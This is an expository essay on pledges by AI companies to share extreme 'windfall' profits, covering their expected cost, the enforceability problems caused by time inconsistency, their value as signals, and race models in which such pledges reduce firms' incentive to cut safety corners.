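# Pledges to share extreme profits from AI: what they cost, whether they bind, and whether they change behaviour

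## What a pledge to share AI profits is, and why its cost is disputed

A pledge to share AI profits is a promise to give away part of the proceeds if artificial intelligence ever makes a company, or its owners, extraordinarily rich. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed one in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Windfall Clause*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, credits the book as the origin of the idea. Under Bostrom's "windfall clause", a firm would pay its shareholders as usual up to a very high ceiling, for example a trillion dollars a year. Any profit above the ceiling would go to all of humanity, evenly or by some other universal moral standard. Bostrom thought firms could begin with a voluntary promise and that law and treaties might follow. He also suggested a version for states, in which a country whose output came to exceed, say, 90% of the world's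 would share the excess.

Bostrom called the promise "substantially costless" to a firm because any given firm is extremely unlikely ever to reach the ceiling, and managers and investors ordinarily ignore such remote possibilities. Yet if many firms signed, humanity would have a valuable guarantee of sharing in the profits if one of them did reach it, "insofar as the commitments could be trusted". Later debate has mostly been about whether the promise is really costless and whether firms can be trusted to keep it.

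### What would have to happen first

These pledges are meant for the arrival of transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses the term more strictly, only for machines that can, without help, do every economically valuable task better than people. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, defines it more loosely as general AI capable enough that its full deployment could profoundly affect the economy, the labour market and national security.

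Windfall profits are a narrower category. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which turned Bostrom's suggestion into a detailed contract, sets the threshold at annual profits, before income tax, of 1% of gross world product, the total output of all countries in a year. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) puts world output in 2017 at $81 trillion, so the threshold for that year would have been $810 billion. This threshold rises as the world economy grows, unlike Bostrom's fixed $1 trillion.

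Transformative AI could arrive without any company earning a windfall. Bostrom raises the possibility that several leading companies selling similar systems might compete on price until most of the gain goes to their customers. A signatory will owe money under its pledge only if transformative AI arrives and that particular company captures a great deal of the money from it. Someone who expects transformative AI within ten years can therefore still think a given signatory is unlikely ever to owe anything.

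### Four forms of the promise

The windfall clause is a pledge by a firm, the signatory, to pay a percentage of its annual profits to a counterparty, a body with the right to receive the money and to sue for it. Payment begins when profits reach a set level, called the trigger. After that, the firm owes money every year, and its managers have to decide each time whether to pay.

Under a cap on returns, investors agree when they buy in that they will receive no more than a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that goes to a nonprofit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, once had such a cap. Because the cap depends on the return on an investment rather than the company's annual profits, it can bind even when those profits are far below 1% of world output. For example, someone who invests $10 million under a hundredfold cap reaches the limit at $1 billion.

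The public's claim can start earliest if companies give shares. In July 2026 Quartz (2026), following the *Financial Times*, described a framework from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleagues. Major American AI companies would each put 5% of their equity into a government fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which turns oil revenue into dividends for the state's residents. A company that hands over 5% of its shares gives up 5% of its value that day, whether or not it ever makes a windfall. This leaves much less to argue about later, because the recipient already owns the claim. A warrant, which is a right to receive or buy shares if stated conditions are met, costs the company less at the start, but the recipient has to wait for those conditions.

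Finally, a founder can promise to give away their personal fortune. This costs other shareholders nothing and needs no board approval. But the promise covers only the founder's own stake, and it often names no one who could sue to enforce it.

### What a remote promise costs

Suppose a firm promises to pay $100 billion, once, if it earns windfall profits. It puts the chance at 1% and the date at twenty years from now, and it discounts future money at 10% a year because it could put its capital to other uses. One per cent of $100 billion is $1 billion. Twenty years of discounting leave about 15 cents of each dollar, so the expected cost today is about $149 million. As a formula:

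expected cost = *p* × *L* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

Here *p* is the probability that the pledge falls due, *L* the sum the firm would then owe, *r* the yearly discount rate and *t* the number of years until payment. The formula assumes that the firm will pay what it owes.

If the chance is instead 10% and the windfall would come ten years from now, the same contract costs $3.9 billion, about 26 times as much. On the day the windfall arrives, it is certain and needs no discounting, so the cost is the full $100 billion. Two people can therefore agree on the wording of a pledge and still disagree widely about its cost, because one of them thinks a windfall is more likely and will come sooner.

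Bostrom's second reason, that managers and investors ignore remote cases, does not depend on this arithmetic. If it holds, the pledge costs nothing rather than a little, because nobody would pay less for the firm's shares on account of it. That is believable for an ordinary company, but much harder to believe for one whose shares investors buy *because* of the remote case. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, describes OpenAI as such a company, "a bet on extreme upside". If most of a company's value lies in its best few outcomes, a pledge that takes half the money in those outcomes also removes a good part of the share price.

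The pledge also has an advantage in that each firm counts only its own chance of winning, while the public's protection adds up across firms. Suppose ten rivals each have a 2% chance of the windfall, and at most one can get it. If all ten sign, there is a 20% chance that one of them will owe the public money, though no firm has counted more than 2%. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most parties might like such a deal because nobody knows for sure who will build advanced AI, and an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are. Redistributing some of the gains would therefore work like insurance and leave most parties better off in expectation. This argument depends on the uncertainty, since a firm that already knew it would win would have no reason to want the insurance.

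### Why anyone should believe it

All of that assumes the pledged money will be paid. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action, so that going back on it is impossible or would leave it worse off. The commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. For a profit pledge, those others include the public, employees, governments and rival AI firms. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models firms racing to build transformative AI, and treats the scheme as workable only if firms have a reason to join and believe that their rivals' promises are real.

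The main obstacle to believing such a pledge is what economists call time inconsistency, where a plan that is best when someone makes it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the standard account of this problem in government policy. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, and the government announces that it will never pay for levees there. Once houses exist, building the levees becomes the best choice. Everyone can see this in advance, so people build the houses and the government pays for the levees. Patents have the same problem. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it freely.

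The patent case applies quite directly to AI profits. A pledge brings goodwill, willing recruits and perhaps calmer rivals early on, so the firm has already had most of the benefits by the time the payment falls due. A board can sign sincerely in 2026, and a different board, acting just as reasonably in its own view, can try to back out in 2046. The problem arises because nothing makes the later decision-maker take account of how the expectation of that decision shaped what people did earlier. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness isn't the cause.

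The remedy is to take away the later choice. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956; later chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described commitment as voluntarily and irreversibly giving up some of one's own freedom of choice. His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would now leave him worse off than not buying, and the haggling ends because the seller can see this. Schelling noted that the seller could still offer the third party a modest sum to call off the bet. A windfall pledge has the same weakness, since a signatory that could buy off or take over the body entitled to sue would have given up very little.

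Schelling counted a corporation's liability to lawsuits among its privileges, because a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign contracts. By that reasoning, a public statement that nobody is entitled to enforce limits a founder's options only as far as the founder's reputation is at stake.

Schelling also advised breaking a large promise into a series of small ones, so that each side can test the other with little at stake. Most profit pledges instead require nothing for years and then an enormous sum. O'Keefe and colleagues move slightly towards Schelling's advice by having signatories pay small amounts as their profits approach the windfall level.

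### Whether signing reveals anything

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and doesn't bind the speaker. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that such talk generally leads people to good outcomes and the view that nobody should ever believe it. A speaker with nothing to gain from lying may as well tell the truth, and listeners can work that out, so cheap talk can still be informative.

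A costly signal persuades in a different way, because it is more costly for people who would otherwise fake it. The model usually cited is Michael Spence's account of education, which *Signaling Games* (2007) places among the earliest work in the field. If studying is harder for less able people, fewer of them will find a degree worth the trouble, so employers can infer something about ability from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful. They could not infer this if studying were equally hard for everyone.

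A court could enforce a binding windfall pledge, so it is more than a statement of intent. But signing can cost a firm that intends to pay more than one that intends to escape. In the example above, a firm that intends to pay faces an expected cost of $149 million. If a second firm with the same prospects intends to escape, and expects lawyers and damages to come to $5 billion, its expected cost is about $7 million. A useful signal would cost the insincere firm more. The gap narrows or even reverses if the first firm would gladly give the money away, because it won't count the full $100 billion as a loss, but outsiders can't observe that willingness and see only that both firms signed.

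Because a windfall is improbable, a pledge costs so little in expectation that almost any firm can afford to sign, and signing may therefore reveal little about the firm. The pledge only matters if the windfall arrives, and by then it is very expensive to keep. In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike pointed out that a signatory with a windfall could rationally spend nearly the whole sum it owed on getting out of paying it.

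A pledge might still be worth having even if it is no evidence of the signatory's motives, because if the contract holds, the signatory has to pay whatever those motives were. Bostrom argued for a pledge as a guarantee of this kind and did not offer the signature as proof of good character.

### Two discounts

Someone deciding what such a promise is worth has to mark it down twice. One discount is for the chance that the windfall never comes. The other is for the chance that it comes and the firm doesn't pay. Write *q* for the probability that the firm honours the pledge once it falls due, and the value to the recipients (if a firm that defaults pays them nothing) is:

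value = *p* × *q* × *L* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

With the earlier numbers and a *q* of 10%, the $149 million falls to about $15 million. Someone who was certain that the firm would pay, but put the odds of a windfall at one in a thousand, would arrive at the same figure. Better drafting, a more independent counterparty or shares handed over at the start could all raise *q*, but no contract term can make a windfall more likely.

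How much each discount matters also depends on who is judging the pledge. An investor or a rival choosing what to do this year should care about both. Someone who wants the pledge as insurance has less reason to mind a low *p*, just as a homeowner doesn't regret buying fire insurance because fires are rare. A low *q* matters more to them, because fire insurance is worthless if the insurer doesn't pay out after a fire.

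The two numbers may not be independent, either. A larger windfall increases what a firm saves by refusing to pay, and gives it more money to buy better lawyers and perhaps political influence. But it also leaves more for shareholders after the firm has paid, which could make the promise easier to honour. Nobody can estimate *q* from past behaviour at this scale, because no company has yet earned 1% of world output and had to choose whether to pay.

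## The view that an early pledge is cheap and worth having

On this view, the best time to ask a company for a share of its windfall is before anyone expects it to have one. The company gives up very little in expectation and can benefit from the promise immediately. O'Keefe and colleagues add that people negotiate better terms while things are calm than after a few have become vastly richer and the rest resent it.

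The six authors wrote their 2020 report at the Centre for the Governance of AI, part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author, described the project's origins in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). Colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute had liked Bostrom's idea for some time but had not pursued it because they weren't sure that directors could lawfully sign such a pledge. O'Keefe began researching that question as an intern in 2018 and then continued with the project. By the time the report came out, he worked at OpenAI, which had also helped to fund the research.

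### The payment schedule

The clause resembles an income tax, with brackets set by profits as a share of gross world product. The rate in each bracket applies only to the profits inside it. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate | The firm's profits in this bracket | Payment |
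|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5 trillion | $488.12 billion |

The firm would owe $488.12 billion for that year, which is a little under 10% of its profits and more than all charitable giving in the United States in 2018.

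The $5 trillion figure is purely illustrative. The date comes from a survey of AI researchers, whose median forecast for machines outperforming people at every economically relevant task was 2061. The figure for world output is an OECD forecast, which according to the paper may leave out the effect of advanced AI. If AI had doubled world output to $536 trillion, the same $5 trillion would fall just short of the 1% threshold, and the firm would owe about $45 billion, less than a tenth of what it owes in the example.

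That may be fair if the extra output has gone to everybody else, but it could have gone to a handful of similar firms, a case O'Keefe himself raised in the Future of Life Institute podcast. Five firms with $5 trillion each would together give about $223 billion of their $25 trillion, because none of them had earned a windfall on its own.

O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause's rates with what companies already pay. A typical Fortune 500 company gives about 1% of its pre-tax earnings to charity, and the 20% rate is just under the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%. In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the 1% bracket. It would have owed roughly $250 million on profits of about $111 billion, while Apple, in second place, would have owed nothing. The 50% rate is close to hypothetical. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that a firm with profits equal to a tenth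 of world output, at a 20% profit margin, would take in at least half of all the revenue in the world.

The small payments due below the windfall level are useful beyond the money they raise. A firm that has paid 1% for several years is used to paying, and the body that receives the money has had to work out how to spend it while the sums were still too small to fight over. Once a firm has paid under a contract, its lawyers will also find it harder to argue that it never meant to be bound. The paper accepts that these early payments may put some firms off signing.

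They also depend on profits not jumping from the lowest bracket straight to the 20% one. The 1% bracket spans a tenfold rise in profits, so a firm whose profits doubled every year relative to the world economy would pass through it in a little over three years. It would make only three or four payments in that time, too few to form much of a habit.

The total bill rises gradually so that a signatory is always better off earning more. Suppose instead that a firm owed 10% of all its profits as soon as they passed 1% of world output. In the 2060 example, the dollar that took it past $2.68 trillion would cost it $268 billion, so it would have a strong reason to avoid earning that dollar. Under the proposed schedule, the same dollar costs 20 cents. The schedule is also meant to leave a signatory enough money to invest and to compete with rivals that haven't signed. It is meant to be easy for outsiders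 to check too, which is one reason it uses familiar tax brackets rather than a smooth curve.

O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he increasingly favoured a trigger based on market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares, rather than on profits. A company can shrink its reported profits by spending more, but it has little reason to lower its own share price. However, it might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. He said of the published schedule that he would be "very surprised if this was ultimately the right way to do this".

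### What signing would cost

To estimate the cost of signing in 2019, O'Keefe and colleagues assume that a firm has a 1% chance, which they call optimistic, of earning the $5 trillion by 2060, and that it otherwise never owes anything. If it does earn that much, it pays $488.12 billion every year forever. They discount these payments at 10% a year, about the return that investors in internet software companies required. Because the first payment is 41 years away, all the payments together are worth only $64.9 billion in 2019, and a 1% chance of owing them has an expected cost of $649 million.

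For comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave $414 million that year, also in 2010 dollars. The authors conclude that the pledge would cost about 60% more than that. If anything, this comparison overstates the pledge's cost, because Gilead's figure covers a single year and the $649 million covers all future years.

The original calculation discounts by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of waiting, whereas the usual method is to divide by 1.1. Over 41 years, the usual method gives about $108 billion for the series and $1.08 billion for the pledge, or about two and a half times Gilead's gift. That is still a small sum for a company with any real chance of earning $5 trillion a year. The choice of method matters far less than the odds and date of the windfall, since a nearer or likelier one would multiply the cost many times over.

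"Cheap" here refers to the pledge's cost in dollars. As a share, the cost is 9.8% of what the firm's chance of a windfall is worth, however remote the windfall is.

The cost of a pledge might not appear in a company's accounts. Ramiro, a commenter on *FHI Report*, the EA Forum post announcing the work, had checked with some accountants. He wrote that under international accounting rules, an obligation this unlikely would probably count as a remote contingent liability, which a company needn't disclose in its annual report. He also thought investors would give a payment forty years off even less weight than ordinary discounting implies. O'Keefe welcomed the practical point but assumed a court would discount in the standard way. Ramiro's comments fit Bostrom's claim that managers and investors ignore such cases. But if shareholders overlook the pledge, the firm still has to hope that the public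 and its recruits will take careful notice of it.

### What a firm gets for signing

The authors expect firms to sign mainly out of self-interest. They list goodwill among customers, easier hiring, and some protection against hostile governments.

As evidence for the value of goodwill, they cite research in which companies that spend more on social responsibility also tend to do better financially. They describe a virtuous cycle in which a good reputation brings in money that pays for more good works. This correlation is weak support for signing a pledge, because profitable companies can afford to be more generous. One of their own sources, the political scientist David Vogel, finds a business case only for firms that have built their identity around responsibility and firms with visible brands that activists might target. The leading AI companies probably belong to one of these groups.

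Hiring is the more interesting motive for making a pledge, because AI companies compete hard for the few researchers they want, and those researchers have strong opinions about their employers. In 2018, staff at Google and Microsoft protested against their companies' military and immigration contracts. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that employees' enthusiasm would be "a pretty big" factor in whether any firm adopted the clause.

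The most striking figure cited for this view is that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. It comes from a Norwegian study, *Is corporate social responsibility associated with lower wages?* (Nyborg and Zhang, 2011), which matched wage records for about 109,000 full-time employees with surveys in which students and young professionals chose their ideal employers and ticked the qualities they associated with each. A firm's score was the share of people who chose it as an ideal employer who also ticked social responsibility. The 38% is the wage difference between a firm scoring 1 and a firm scoring 0, a wider gap than any in the surveys, where no firm scored above 0.88.

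The figure also isn't adjusted for industry, so part of it may be the gap between, say, health care and oil. When Nyborg and Zhang controlled for industry and other aspects of a firm's reputation, including gender equality, the gap shrank to 18% for men and about 6% for women. Their sample included only firms that several people had named as an ideal employer, and the result is again a correlation.

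The same study's evidence is mixed for the kind of specialist an AI company wants. The pay gap was about 20% among men educated beyond high school. But there was no clear relationship between pay and social responsibility in a smaller sample of young professionals in fields such as engineering, IT and law, which used self-reported wages.

Experiments give the hiring motive better support. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a real firm and recruited workers from more than 1,100 job seekers. Presenting the firm as socially responsible raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% increase in wages would. *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, introduces work by Colonnelli and colleagues, who ran an experiment with Brazil's largest job platform. Job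 seekers preferred responsible firms on average, and the preference was strongest among highly educated and politically liberal people, which sounds promising for an AI company.

Why workers care is less clear. *Corporate social responsibility as a signal in the labor market* (2026) tested the idea that they read a company's good works as a sign of how it will treat them if they fall on hard times. The overall results did not fully support this idea. If workers do reason this way, they may learn little about their own treatment from a pledge to share profits with strangers in 2060.

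Unlike all of this, a windfall clause might never require the firm to do anything. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the goodwill depends on convincing people that the firm means to pay, which they call a challenging bar to meet. O'Keefe illustrated the difficulty in the podcast by offering on the spot to give 75% of his first trillion dollars to charity.

Still, the benefit doesn't have to be large. At a 10% discount rate, goodwill worth $108 million a year, starting next year and never fading, would cover the $1.08 billion. For a company that spends $5 billion a year on staff, that is a saving of about 2%. If the goodwill lasted only ten years, the company would need to save about 3.5% a year during that time. Both savings are small compared with the effects in the hiring studies, so the pledge could pay for itself even if recruits cared about it only a fraction as much as they care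 about what a company does today.

*The Windfall Clause* also points out that a firm would gain from signing even if the total benefits and costs were equal, because the benefits begin the day it signs and it pays only decades later. This timing gives the firm a good reason to sign, but no reason to pay when the time comes.

By the same reasoning, a sensible board becomes less likely to sign as a windfall becomes more likely, because the expected cost rises, so O'Keefe and colleagues warn that "the clock is ticking". They also infer that, if managers are looking after their shareholders, a signature is mild evidence that the firm does *not* expect a windfall soon. The firms most willing to sign may therefore be those least likely ever to owe anything. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest asking for a smaller share from firms with better prospects, so that the expected cost of signing is more nearly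 equal across firms.

### Whether a pledge can be cheap for firms and valuable to everyone else

The claims that an early pledge is cheap and that it is worth having seem to contradict each other. If the public's expected gain equals the firms' expected loss, a pledge that costs firms almost nothing is worth almost nothing to the public. O'Keefe and colleagues give two replies to this objection.

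Some benefits of an early pledge don't depend on a windfall ever happening. People who know they would share in the proceeds may worry less about AI, and countries that expect to gain may be less tempted to do something destabilising. Signing also strengthens the norm that companies should develop AI for the common good.

It is hard to know how much this would reassure people. In the podcast, O'Keefe described a possible "Windfall Trust" that would benefit everyone in the world equally, perhaps through a separate trust for every 100,000 people. If eight billion people shared the $488 billion equally, each would get $61 a year, which would not reassure someone who had lost a job to a machine. A firm that earned 10% of world output in 2060 would owe about $4.8 trillion, or about $600 per person. That would make a big difference to the poorest people but would not replace a wage in a rich country.

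The paper's other reply is that shareholders discount a payment in 2060 heavily, but the public should not apply the same discount to many of the things the clause might protect. If a few people gained lasting control of the world's wealth and power, the long-run future would be worse by almost the same amount whether this happened in 2040 or 2060.

The value of a pledge depends heavily on the discount rate. At 10% a year, a 1% chance of $488.12 billion a year from 2060 is worth $1.08 billion today. At 3%, it is worth about $50 billion. A government using the lower rate could therefore value a pledge at 46 times what a firm using the higher rate would, even if they agreed on every fact about it.

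But this reply works better for political stability than for money. A government that could also earn 10% on its investments would do better to set aside $1.08 billion now than to wait for the pledge, whatever it thinks about future generations. O'Keefe and colleagues do limit the argument to non-monetary goods, so its strength depends on how much the clause would do to prevent a lasting concentration of power. They admit that the clause would share the profits from advanced AI but leave control of the technology in private hands.

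The report gives a simpler answer elsewhere. Moving money from the shareholders of the richest company in history to people with very little can help the recipients far more than it hurts the shareholders, because each dollar matters more to someone poor. This argument doesn't depend on anyone feeling reassured in advance or on a special discount rate, but the money does have to reach people who need it, and the report leaves most of the design of a system for doing that to later work.

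The $649 million figure leaves out the clause's effect on a firm's later decisions. In the comments on *FHI Report*, a former equity analyst writing as Larks objected that a clause that is cheap to sign could badly distort those decisions. He imagined a project that returns 20% before tax. After corporate tax of about 25% and a clause payment of 50%, investors would keep only 5%, less than the 10% return they require, and the firm would probably drop the project even if it was useful to society. His example uses the top rate, which applies only above 10% of world output. At the 20% rate investors would keep 11%, which is enough for this project, but many less profitable ones would still be lost.

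Larks also pointed to a well-known economic result, named after Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, that taxing investment returns slows long-run growth and eventually makes everyone poorer. The usual reply is that people care less about the distant future. Anyone who defends the clause by arguing that the public should discount the future very little cannot easily give that reply, because a low discount rate also gives more weight to lost growth.

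O'Keefe conceded that the report had not dealt adequately with the economic case against taxing companies, and that the clause would discourage some innovation. But he thought the benefits probably outweighed the loss, partly because enormous AI profits are likely to come with enormous risks to other people. He also told the Future of Life Institute that not every step towards more powerful AI is an improvement.

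### How far the authors themselves would go

O'Keefe and colleagues never recommended that companies adopt the clause as written. They describe themselves as "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted". In the shorter conference version of their paper, they grant that taxation might be better overall. They argue for the clause there largely because it would be easier to achieve, since it requires persuading a few firms instead of a political majority, and because it could send money across borders. They also say that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it would unavoidably give firms and investors perverse incentives.

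They believed the idea deserved more work, and that a public discussion of it would be useful even if it ended in rejecting it. When the podcast's host asked why the world needs a windfall clause, O'Keefe replied that he wouldn't say it does, and called it one mechanism that might solve some of the problems.

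## The view that shared winnings make developers more careful

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause mainly as a way to share money, but other researchers have argued that it would also make AI development safer. If the first firm to build transformative AI keeps all the winnings, every firm has a reason to cut corners to get there first. A promise to share the winnings makes coming second less of a loss, so firms have less reason to rush. On this view, some of a pledge's most useful effects occur during the race, before any payment is due.

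### A race in which caution costs speed

The argument builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

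A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A firm that would lose most of its market to the winner has high enmity even if it doesn't dislike the winner.

Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.5, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader would like to be perfectly safe, but then the runner-up could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. So the leader lowers its safety to 0.4, where the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking. To win, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety to just under 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 to the runner-up, because it has a 40% chance of a payoff of 0.5.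 This leaves a 60% chance of a disaster that both firms wanted to avoid.

The leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the maximum capability is 2, the average risk of disaster over all possible draws is 22.9%. In 56% of draws, the lead is at least 0.5 and there is no risk. In the rest, the risk averages slightly more than 50%.

The danger therefore comes from the runner-up's temptation to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. Participants who were behind in a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

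Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when firms know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With the same numbers, the risk is 18.75% if each firm knows only its own capability, and zero if neither firm knows its own or its rival's. A firm that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions, while a firm that knows neither capability would only slightly improve its chance of winning by cutting them.

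This result may not hold when firms can respond to each other during the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that adjust their speed continuously and find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. If the firms have an understanding that both will go slowly, one can speed up and build a lead before the other notices. The calculations below assume that capabilities are public.

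### What a pledge changes

Bova and colleagues added a windfall clause to this model. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and each firm has a "donation enmity" *d* towards the causes that receive it. At a donation enmity of 0, a firm values the donated profits as highly as profits it keeps. At 1, it regards the donation as no better than a disaster. If no disaster happens, the payoffs are:

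winner: 1 − τ*d*

loser: (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *d*)

Suppose firms pledge half the prize and donation enmity is 0.2. Winning is now worth 0.9 instead of 1, and losing is worth 0.65 instead of 0.5. Losing used to cost a firm half the value of winning, and it now costs about 28%. That 28% is the new effective enmity, and the general formula for it is:

effective enmity = *e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*)

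The leader's safety level is now its lead divided by this smaller number. With a lead of 0.2, it can maintain a safety level of 0.72 instead of 0.4, because the runner-up has less reason to try to overtake it.

The table gives averages over all draws, calculated from the two papers' formulas with two firms, a maximum capability of 2, an enmity of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.2.

| Pledge | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
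|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 22.9% | 0.578 |
| 9.8% of the prize, sure to be paid | 0.46 | 21.2% | 0.595 |
| Half, with a one-in-four chance of payment | 0.45 | 20.8% | 0.599 |
| Half, sure to be paid | 0.28 | 13.2% | 0.672 |
| All of it, sure to be paid | 0 | 0% | 0.800 |

A firm that pledges to give away half its winnings is better off, and about three-quarters of its gain comes from the lower risk of disaster. The rest comes from insurance, since a firm that might lose would rather the money go to causes it likes than to a rival.

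The 9.8% row uses the average rate that a firm earning $5 trillion would pay under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule. At that rate the risk falls by less than two percentage points, even if everyone is certain of payment. The striking results of Bova and colleagues come from pledges of half the prize or more, whereas under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule a firm would pay half only on profits above a tenth of world output.

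The results also depend on how much firms value the profits they donate. A donation enmity of 0.2 means that a firm values donated profits 80% as much as profits it keeps, which is a lot to expect of ordinary shareholders. With a half pledge in this example, firms gain from signing only if they value donated profits at least about 61% as much as kept profits. In this model, the pledge makes firms careful only because it gives the losers something they value. If donations were worth nothing to firms, the formula would leave enmity unchanged, because the payoffs from winning and losing would shrink in the same proportion.

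Bova and colleagues note that firms' donation enmity depends on how the money is allocated. Letting signatories help choose the causes might reduce this enmity by making them value the donations more, but it would also make the counterparty somewhat less independent.

### Why the odds cancel and doubt about payment does not

Bova and colleagues point out that this argument holds even if a windfall is unlikely. The probability of a windfall multiplies every payoff by the same factor, so it doesn't change their relative size. If there is only a 1% chance that the race produces a windfall, then under the half pledge winning safely is worth 0.009 instead of 0.9, and losing safely is worth 0.0065 instead of 0.65. Coming second is still worth about 28% less than winning, so the runner-up is just as tempted to overtake and the leader chooses the same level of safety.

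This partly answers the worry that a cheap pledge won't change behaviour. A firm can sign when a windfall looks remote, and the clause starts to affect its decisions once it takes the prospect of transformative AI seriously. By then the firm is weighing the potential profits against the danger, and the low odds it assumed when signing no longer matter.

Doubt about payment works differently, because it applies only to the donated part of the prize. If everyone thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the winner will pay, a 50% pledge affects behaviour like a 12.5% pledge that is sure to be paid. The risk falls only to 20.8%, so the pledge loses more than three-quarters of its safety benefit. With the 9.8% pledge, the same doubt leaves the risk at 22.5%, barely below the risk with no pledge.

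The two discounts on a pledge's value, for the chance that no windfall occurs and the chance that the winner won't share it, affect safety quite differently. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a windfall that is certain to be shared would make firms more careful than a likely windfall that nobody expects the winner to share.

The cancellation also requires that being careful costs nothing if the windfall never comes. But AI companies sell products while they race, so a firm that delays a release for three months of testing loses sales now, whether or not a windfall comes later. If a windfall is very unlikely, those lost sales could outweigh any change the pledge makes to the distant prize, and the odds of a windfall matter again. The argument therefore fits decisions about a system that might itself bring the windfall better than it fits everyday product launches.

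### Joining and leaving

Bova and colleagues find that firms have more to gain from a clause when the race is more dangerous. They test this by asking how much firms could dislike the donations and still be willing to pledge the whole prize. In the worked example with two firms, the limit is a donation enmity of about 0.42. The same formulas give a limit of about 0.67 for five firms. Five competitors are more likely to be close together, which makes the race without a clause riskier, and each has a smaller chance of winning. Firms would therefore be willing to pledge the whole prize even if they valued the donation at only about a third of it.

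They also ask whether firms would want to leave once they learned who was ahead. They conclude that firms rarely would, because for any donation enmity up to 0.5 the leader prefers at least one clause to an unsafe race. They add that the leader might want to weaken a strong early clause, but would still prefer it to none.

This last claim is too strong. Under the paper's own condition, the leader in the worked example prefers the half pledge to no pledge only if its lead is below 0.45. The lead is larger than that in about 60% of draws. In those draws the leader is safe, or nearly safe, without any pledge, so the pledge only costs it money.

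If the leader could cancel the clause in all those cases, the average risk of disaster would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points, because a firm with a big lead doesn't need to cut corners. But the public would lose the money, so anyone who supports the clause as a way of sharing the proceeds needs a contract that the leader can't leave, even when leaving wouldn't affect the risk.

### If one firm refuses to sign

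Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs, like a crowdfunding campaign that charges nobody unless it meets its target. A calculation with their payoffs shows why this helps. If one of the two firms makes the half pledge alone, its expected payoff falls slightly, from 0.578 to 0.574, while its rival's rises to 0.669. The rival would get 0.672 by signing too, so it has almost no reason to sign. Under the all-must-sign rule, the rival gets only 0.578 if it refuses, which gives it a clear reason to sign.

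The rule gives up the benefit of a lone pledge, which would have reduced the risk to about 18.5%, nearly half of the improvement from two pledges. Most of that reduction comes from the draws in which the signatory leads, because its rival knows it will get something even if it loses. When the signatory is behind, its pledge does little to reassure the firm ahead.

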